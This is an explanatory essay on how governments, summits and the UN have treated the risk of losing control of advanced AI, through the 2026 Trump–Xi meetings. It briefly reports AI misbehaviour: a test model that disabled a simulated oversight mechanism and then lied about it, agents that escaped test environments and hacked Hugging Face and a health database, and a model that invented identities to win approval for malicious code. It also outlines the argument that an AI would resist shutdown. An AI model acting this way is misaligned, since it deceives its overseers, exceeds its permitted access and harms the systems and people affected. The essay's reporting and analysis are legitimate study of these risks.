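# Why national leaders may not prioritise the risk of losing control of advanced AI

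## The risks in question and how a summit agenda is made

Some of the researchers and executives who build advanced artificial intelligence warn that people could lose control of it, and that everyone on Earth could die as a result. No government can remove that danger alone, because companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable systems. Heads of government could act together, or at least discuss the danger when they meet. Whether they do depends a lot on politics, but also on what the danger is, how likely experts think it is, and how officials choose what leaders such as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met in 2026, will discuss in their few hours together.

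### Loss of control, extinction risk and misuse

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, is the closest thing to an official scientific account of these dangers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the latest edition, and the published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and people either cannot get control back or could do so only at enormous cost. A chatbot that threatens a user, as one early model did, does not meet this definition if its developer can still switch it off.

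Three conditions must hold for people to lose control of an AI system in this sense. The system must be able to get around its overseers, for example by deceiving them, planning over long periods or copying itself to other computers. It must also tend to use those abilities against people's wishes, either because somebody instructs it to or because training gave it goals that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. Finally, people must have put it somewhere it can do damage. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities than a system that helps run a power grid and can rent computers online.

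Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. This could happen through loss of control or through misuse, which is harm that people do on purpose with AI. For instance, a small group could use a model to design a very lethal virus and then release it. Most misuse would be far less harmful.

The difference matters a good deal to a government. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of potential misuse in which scientists showed that an AI system built to find medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. An official who hears this knows how to respond, because chemical weapons are already illegal, police and intelligence services already look for people who want them, and some ministry is already responsible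 for the issue.

Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which researchers told a model to reach its goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about what it had done. Nobody was hurt and there is nobody to arrest, so an official can reasonably take it for an engineering fault that the company should fix.

The same ordering appears in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which was led by Chinese and British academics and does not represent any government. The report puts misuse and crime among the most pressing concerns, along with false information and failures in critical systems, because these harms have already happened. It lists loss of control under catastrophic risks, whose triggers it calls "insufficiently understood", and recommends that governments assess these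 risks in advance. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, people in AI policy often go further and treat loss of control as close to science fiction.

### From loss of control to extinction

The usual argument that people could lose control of advanced AI, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, starts from the difficulty of stating precisely what one wants. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found he could not eat. The next step is that, whatever goal a system has, it will be helped by staying in operation, gathering resources, becoming more capable and keeping its goals unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. AI may also begin to improve AI, with each round speeding up the next, until it far exceeds human intelligence, a possibility the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965.

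At some point people would notice that the system was not doing what they meant and try to shut it down or change its goals. It would resist, because it could not achieve its goals once shut down. If by then it were far better than people at planning, persuading and finding weaknesses, they could not regain control.

Small versions of the early steps exist. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to do something competently, but not what its trainers intended. The later steps depend on abilities that systems lacked, according to evidence from before December 2025. Systems lost track of long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves. That judgement soon became outdated, and by September 2026 Axios' *AI's extinction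 debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, cyber capability and the ability to speed up AI research.

The argument so far concludes that people would be unable to regain control, not that they would die. Proponents usually add that a system seeking ever more energy, land and material for its own purposes would take what humans need to live. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) find this step weak in much of the literature. They argue that writers often imply that losing control of AI systems means losing the ability to shape the world, without showing concretely how one leads to the other. They also point out that AI far below superintelligence could disrupt things people depend on, such as the food supply, without "taking control" of anything.

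Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, distinguishes between losing control of AI and the deaths that could follow. He wrote in September 2026 that if companies build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently. If that happens, he wrote, "most people could die".

Other critics reject an earlier step in the argument. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as not killing everyone. The coin experiment is some evidence against her, since it shows that a system can be competent and still pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. But the experiment used a simple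 agent in a game, so it can't settle what a system that can discuss ethics would care about. Some experts think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others think that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Another objection concerns how much attention extinction risk gets, not how probable it is. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, sees talk of extinction as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that present problems deserve full attention. Swoboda and colleagues examined this argument premise by premise and found no evidence for a central premise, that talk of extinction drives hype and investment. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in both investment and worry. Even if Gebru were right about motives, the danger would be no smaller, though a busy leader would have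 a reason to distrust the people warning about it.

### What experts estimate

Individual estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control superintelligence. The people on such lists are not a representative sample, so surveys are a better guide to what researchers in the field think.

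*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the best-known survey, which reached 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It asked in several ways how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and the median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the version. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most versions counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" along with extinction, so these are not estimates of extinction alone. Answers were higher for catastrophe through human inability to control AI than for catastrophe from AI by any route, although the narrower event can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so chance may explain part of the gap, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

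Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them assumed the perspective of "AI doomers". AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that every respondent had answered in two different ways and that four wordings gave similar results. That is a fair answer to the charge that one loaded phrase produced the numbers, but it doesn't quite address Dietterich's point that asking for a probability of extinction at all makes the idea look more serious than it is.

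An open-ended question produced very different answers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked 4,260 researchers to describe in their own words the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 10.6% named malicious use. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or match its risks. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. A head of government could hold both views too.

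Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, have estimated a lower risk of human extinction from AI than AI experts have. Grace and colleagues report that in a 2022 exercise, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

All of these answers date from 2022 to 2024, before the most recent advances, and opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (work on the most capable general models). In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic and 39% said faster. The two surveys differ in sample and wording, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of a shift.

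The estimate that drew the most public attention came in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one, as Fortune (2026) reported. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

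Hubinger's figure is close to the survey medians but much more alarming, because he was talking about actual extinction within ten years, while the surveys allowed for a century or more and for outcomes short of extinction. His figure is also one person's judgement about something that has never happened, so there are no past cases to check it against.

### How a summit agenda is made

Officials settle most of a summit's agenda in the weeks or months before the leaders meet. Before Joe Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Vienna in May and in Malta in September, and Wang came to Washington in October. In such talks, each side raises possible subjects and learns which ones the other will accept and what it wants in return.

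The negotiators mainly look for deliverables, which are results the leaders can announce at the end. The Woodside summit produced a return to high-level talks between the two militaries and cooperation against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. In exchange for the fentanyl deal, the United States took a Chinese police forensics institute off a trade blacklist.

A subject that gives leaders nothing to announce tends to drop off the agenda because no ministry pushes for it, nobody has drafted a text, and the aide who raises it with the leader risks an awkward exchange with nothing to show afterwards. Loss of control is hard to turn into an announcement. Governments can ban fentanyl ingredients by name, but experts do not agree on what combination or level of abilities would make an AI system capable of escaping control.

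Time is also short. Biden and Xi had about four hours at Woodside. If interpreters speak after each leader, a four-hour meeting allows roughly two hours of talk, or ten minutes each for a dozen subjects. A leader can still bring up whatever he likes. At Reykjavik in 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev went far beyond their briefs and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, though they left without an agreement.

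Afterwards each government publishes its own summary, or readout, and the two need not match. After Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, the American readout included their agreement that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, but the Chinese readout did not. Leaders may therefore have discussed a subject that a readout omits, and including a subject may only show that one side wanted the public to know about it. A joint statement is stronger evidence because both sides had to accept the wording.

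### Five levels of attention

So "the leaders talked about it" can mean very little or a great deal. It helps to sort leaders' attention into five levels, from the least demanding to the most.

1. A remark by a leader. In September 1988 Margaret Thatcher warned in a speech to the Royal Society in London that humanity might be changing the climate. The speech made news, but no other government had to answer it.
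2. An agenda item. Barack Obama raised Chinese hacking of American companies with Xi at Sunnylands, California, in June 2013. Xi's officials had to prepare a response, though not to agree to anything.
3. Standing talks. After Woodside the two countries set up a working group on narcotics, which first met in Beijing in January 2024. Officials then have a reason to keep working on a subject between summits. Such talks are easy to stop, however: China suspended a similar group on hacking in 2014, after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers.
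4. A written commitment. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years.
5. A limit whose observance is checked. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit factories and storage sites, and they verified that the United States had destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. Checks don't prevent every breach. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the same inspection body later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017.

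## How much attention different governments pay

Summit diplomacy on loss of control began at level 4 of that scale, when governments included the danger in a written declaration at the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. By February 2026 the summits' final texts no longer mentioned it. The subject came up again at the United Nations in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems.

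### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted his country to become the home of global AI safety regulation, and he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Besides misuse, they named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

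The governments promised only to identify the risks together, build their own national policies, support a network of researchers and meet again. None of them agreed to limit anything, and the declaration allowed each country's approach to differ.

Six months later, in Seoul, leaders and ministers agreed separate texts, neither of which China signed. The Australian government published both in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU referred only to a "broad range of risks". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Researchers describe similar ways that control could be lost.

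The ministers also planned to work out thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would count as severe unless somebody reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in Paris. These thresholds could have been the start of a real limit. But ministers signed this part, so it is weaker evidence of what heads of government cared about.

The Paris statement of February 2025 included no thresholds. The French organisers dismissed existential risk (human extinction and comparable disasters) and concentrated on jobs, energy, open models and AI in the public interest. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI. In the final text (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information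 integrity" (roughly, false or manipulated content).

J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain also refused, the Indian news agency ANI reported, while 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed.

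The two governments refused for almost opposite reasons. The American government warned that regulation could slow innovation, whereas a British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Britain was not pressing for more attention to loss of control, however, and days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

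The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced a declaration that never uses the words "safety" or "risk" and uses "voluntary" ten times. In it, governments recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and took note of various platforms, playbooks and guiding principles. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 endorsing countries on the day of publication. The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran.

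The final security paragraph of that text already appeared, word for word, in a revised draft that EU officials circulated nine days before the summit's date (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), so leaders did not remove the danger in last-minute negotiations. The United States could endorse the declaration without accepting any rules. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026).

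| Summit text | On losing control or catastrophe | Endorsed by | US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "issues of control"; "catastrophic" harm | 28 countries, EU | Both |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | Nothing specific | 10 countries, EU | US only |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Models that "evade human oversight" | 27 countries, EU | US only |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing | 58 countries, EU, African Union | China only |
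| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | 90 countries, EU, a UN farming fund | Both |

The wording weakened more because hosts and governments changed than because more countries had to agree to it. France and India wanted to talk about investment and access, and in January 2025 Trump replaced Biden, whose administration had signed both the Bletchley and the Seoul texts. The need for wider agreement probably contributed, but the Bletchley signatories already included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, a group broad enough to make agreement difficult.

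The final texts also understate what officials were doing. Governments kept paying for advice about loss of control while their leaders stopped mentioning it in joint statements. Work on the International AI Safety Report continued throughout, and new editions came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

### The subject returns at the United Nations

The UN Security Council first met on AI in July 2023. China did not want AI to turn into a "runaway horse", while the United States objected to its use for censorship or repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The Council debated AI again in September 2025. Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" there too, the Arms Control Association reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A day later the General Assembly,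 which includes every UN member state, opened a "global dialogue" on AI governance, where delegates discussed the technology's social, economic and scientific effects.

On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

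France called the Council's meeting on loss of control, and it had to show that AI was a matter of international peace and security. It argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. France's case for the Council taking up the subject was therefore about misuse rather than loss of control, presumably because the Council already deals with weapons.

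Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs a new UN scientific panel on AI, told the UN Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We could lose control of the future to AI", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole if managed poorly.

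Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes fairly specific requests from the speakers. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for passing on warnings. Amodei proposed starting with a narrow agreement that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for ways to verify commitments and for common tests for loss of control and misuse.

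Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagreed with the tone. Although his company was the one that AI agents had attacked, he warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were a person spread fear and should not drive decisions. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do.

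A diplomat who doubted the executives' sincerity also had some evidence. Amodei and Altman said they would slow down if they saw a threat, but their companies had both released new models in the week since the two men first called for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so their positions matter most. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarised all five for the Chinese news agency Xinhua:

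- France wanted countries to write rules together within the UN, so that control keeps pace with capability.
- Britain wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and that companies are open about it.
- China called for solidarity and for equal weight on development and security.
- Russia agreed that human control comes first, but wanted each state to decide on controls for itself.
- The United States said that rapid progress was no reason to press pause.

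Kratsios added that worries about control did not justify new global governance structures. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. This opposition ruled out a binding resolution, and the meeting amounted to an agenda item (level 2). It still forced five powerful governments to state a public position on loss of control, which no summit since Seoul had done.

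António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further than most member states. Shortly before the General Assembly session, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In his speech to the Assembly, he asked for an AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, as Xinhua reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November he called on countries to develop such a framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

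If governments agreed to the oversight Guterres wants, AI risk could move to level 5, where there is a limit and someone checks that it is followed. But a Secretary-General cannot force any country to negotiate. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for this oversight.

For now the UN offers ongoing talks through the scientific panel and the global dialogue. Daniel Forti, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told Borenstein and Peltz that the UN is not leading on AI but has not yet been shut out.

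### Smaller groups and the Paris Call

Governments that cannot get everyone to agree can act with those that are willing. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have models tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), noted that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

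The Paris Call is a written commitment, like the Bletchley declaration, but its promises are somewhat more practical. Companies that build frontier models accepted them directly, though Google and Meta did not sign. Company commitments matter because companies run the tests and usually learn of incidents first. Government support is much weaker than it was for Bletchley, with six countries instead of 28 and without the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The phrase "where appropriate" also leaves open who decides whether a test is needed.

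Britain plans to raise the issue in a larger group, the G20 forum of the world's largest economies, which it will chair in 2027. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain will make control of AI central to the G20's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. He said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain can raise the subject with them there, but the group works by consensus and the United States clearly rejected the idea in New York.

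### What counts of speeches and documents show

Khalilur Rahman, president of the UN General Assembly, said in September 2026 that 128 delegations had raised AI in that year's general debate, up from five in 2022. That is about two in three of the 194 speakers. AI came up in more speeches than climate change or human rights did, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). The 2022 debate took place in September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

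Parliaments are also discussing AI more often. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries rose by 21.3% from 2023 to 2024 and had grown ninefold since 2016.

Both figures are about AI in general, and most of what politicians say about AI has nothing to do with losing control of it. Rahman listed control, accountability and fair access as the main questions, but "control" in a UN speech may well mean which countries and companies own the technology. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, warned in his speech that AI might soon decide what happens on the battlefield, while Trump rejected regulation in his, yet each counts as one mention in a count of delegations.

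A narrower search term does not solve the problem, because the phrase "loss of control" appears in none of the texts from the four summits. A search for it would score both the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations at zero, even though governments warned of catastrophe in the first and left risk out of the second entirely. Searching for "safety" would produce false matches. The word appears four times in the Paris statement, once as part of the Bletchley summit's name and never in connection with controlling AI.

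Counts are still useful for tracking one subject over time in one kind of document, as with the jump from five delegations to 128. But they cannot show what speakers meant, how much they cared about the subject, or whether they would give up anything for it.

Reading whole documents avoids some of these errors. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (July 2026), Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan studied 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also studied the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They judged the collection too small and too varied for automated text analysis, so they read each document in full and graded it by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety. They also graded the strategies on how specific their plans were.

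Every one of the 14 strategies received a "high" grade for emphasis on development. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Grade for safety | National AI strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin, Mauritania |

A high grade here does not mean concern about loss of control. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as power concentrating in a few companies or states and AI pursuing goals that conflict with human welfare. Nearly all the attention to safety went to proximate risks, with little sustained discussion of structural ones. Loss of control is only one of the structural risks, so discussion of it must have been even rarer.

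In several countries, the speeches put less weight on safety than the strategies did. Ethiopia's strategy earned a medium-high grade for safety, but its public statements earned a low one. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI", which seems to mean that falling behind is the greater danger. Specialists and consultants often write strategies, so the speeches are probably a better guide to what leaders themselves care about.

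In their study, Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language and included only statements mainly about AI. They don't report checking whether a second reader would give the same grades. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the continent's most engaged governments. Iluobe and Selvan infer that attention elsewhere in Africa is probably lower, which seems right.

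### What governments gain from the subject

A country without the largest AI companies can try to influence the technology by hosting a summit, as Britain did in 2023. India hoped its own summit would present it as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Wanting a role explains why a government offers to host, but not which danger it puts first. Britain chose catastrophic risk and reached a written commitment, while India chose access and growth, and loss of control did not reach even the lowest level in the text agreed at its summit.

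France's public stance on existential risk from AI has changed considerably. In February 2025 the organisers of its AI summit dismissed the risk. Nineteen months later its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the state of AI to the runaway computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the dawn of the atomic age. Macron was president throughout, and France still had AI companies to promote, but AI systems had become far more capable and AI agents had carried out real break-ins. These incidents may not be what changed French minds, but the shift suggests that a country's economic interests don't fix its position.

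Having AI companies to promote pushes governments to talk about opportunity, as Macron did in his investment announcement and Vance did in his speech. This pressure does not come simply from what the companies request, since in New York the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international standards and the US government refused. Trump's remark on the subject at the UN, which he made in order to reject rules, counts as level 1 attention (a remark by a leader). China has endorsed the declarations of three of the four summits, including Bletchley, but at the Security Council it spoke of development alongside security and made no commitment on loss of control.

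A common explanation is that governments with urgent development needs see AI safety as a luxury that can wait until people have electricity, schools and clinics. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman, has said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while many Africans lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses from AI are already reaching African countries. This is a good reason to take those harms seriously, but it does little to show that a finance minister in Lusaka should spend time on loss of control. Another of their explanations, that officials find familiar harms easier to act on, better explains why leaders may neglect loss of control.

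Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed two warnings drafted by other countries, the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement on models that evade oversight, but they barely mention the risk of losing control of AI in what they publish at home. They also have little power over it. African countries account for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models, so a Kenyan or Rwandan president who became convinced of the danger would have no frontier company to regulate and would have to persuade the US and Chinese governments.

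## What happened at the Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December. Their governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. After the third meeting, an American minister described an understanding about AI in war. None of these results limits what companies may build.

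### Beijing, May

Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May was the first by an American president since 2017. Specialists had expected a long list of technology disputes to come up, with AI safety as one item alongside supply chains, export controls and national security, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published at Stanford University.

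The leaders discussed AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from a security research centre in Beijing, describes "constructive exchanges" and an agreement to launch a dialogue between the two governments. Chow (2026), writing in the South China Morning Post, called it a new round of talks on AI safety in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. These descriptions differ slightly, because a dialogue on AI could be entirely about trade. Even "safety" can mean keeping terrorists from using a model, without covering the risk that the model itself escapes control.

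The American government promoted the trip to the public for its economic benefits, not for anything to do with AI. The full title of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) named workers, farmers and industry as the beneficiaries. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Chinese leaders wanted above all to extend the truce in the trade war and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

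Observers disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the visit had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from a conservative American think tank, reported few major new deals and no change in the underlying competition. Both can be right, since agreeing to start talks requires very little of either country. On the scale of attention, AI was an agenda item in Beijing (level 2), with a promise of standing talks (level 3) to follow.

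Former American officials told Chow in July that such talks were worth having because they would give the US government insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An official can want that information without believing in extinction risk. The same reasoning applies to the Chinese side, so both delegations have a reason to listen more than they speak.

### What raised the subject in September

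The two governments were planning to discuss AI in Washington well before the public alarm of September. Reuters revealed the planned dialogue on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026), which reported that summer that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were set to top the agenda. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, and Chinese state media and commentators argued that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared China was getting ahead. They also expected tighter American controls to follow.

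Then Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), he described the company and its rivals as "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, supported him and gave an estimate of the chance of extinction. Coming from a current employee, this made the story harder to dismiss as one man's quarrel with his employer.

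Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company was also slowing development, and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes both announcements and reports Amodei's warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

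Amodei's essay was more useful for a summit than a bare prediction of extinction, because he argued that stricter regulation would require cooperation between the United States and China, whose leaders were about to meet. But he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. A Chinese official who read both parts had reason to suspect that the argument for cooperation was meant to serve that goal.

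The break-ins by OpenAI's agents added to the alarm, as did the revelation in August that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. Reporters could now describe what AI systems had done without human approval, as well as what researchers feared they might do.

Trump at first rejected the warnings, calling fears that AI threatened humanity's existence a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. The Chinese leadership and state-backed media, meanwhile, dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" intended to help the United States win. In Ireland that month, Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins".

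AI was already on the public agenda in July, so Coxon's resignation and the slowdown announcements did not put it there. They probably had more effect on what the two presidents had to say about it. In a quiet month, the announcement of an AI dialogue might have attracted little attention. By late September, journalists were treating the leaders' handling of AI as one of the main questions of the visit, and they would have noticed if the leaders had said nothing about it.

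### The preparatory talks

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade negotiations, led the talks before the summit. Their teams discussed AI as part of wider economic and trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. The two governments wanted an AI dialogue to communicate shared concerns, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026).

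The American side arrived with a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, and Bessent concentrated on setting up the channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

A communication channel is close to an ideal outcome for a summit. Negotiators can describe it in one sentence, neither country has to give up chips or models, and leaders can announce it before anyone has decided how it will work. Trump could also agree to it without accepting that people might lose control of AI. He only had to accept that something could go wrong with an AI system and that the other government might want to know, which was hard to dispute after a summer of break-ins by AI agents.

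Bessent and He were convenient people to negotiate it because they already dealt with each other on trade and had access to their presidents. A new group of scientists would have needed time to gain that access. But the two men now negotiate AI safety alongside tariffs and chip controls, so either side could withhold cooperation on it to gain something else.

### Washington, September

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, with the main talks on the 24th. A few hours before the talks, Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that "super intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added that China held the same position and that the guardrail was the Department of Justice.

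Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and says "super intelligence", or SI, instead. The White House uses SI to mean AI of every kind. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, so an agreement on SI sounds as if it concerns the systems that Coxon and Hubinger fear.

Xi, by contrast, spoke publicly at the arrival ceremony of a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described the day's comments as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. "Jointly" slightly overstates this, since Trump used his comments to oppose any change.

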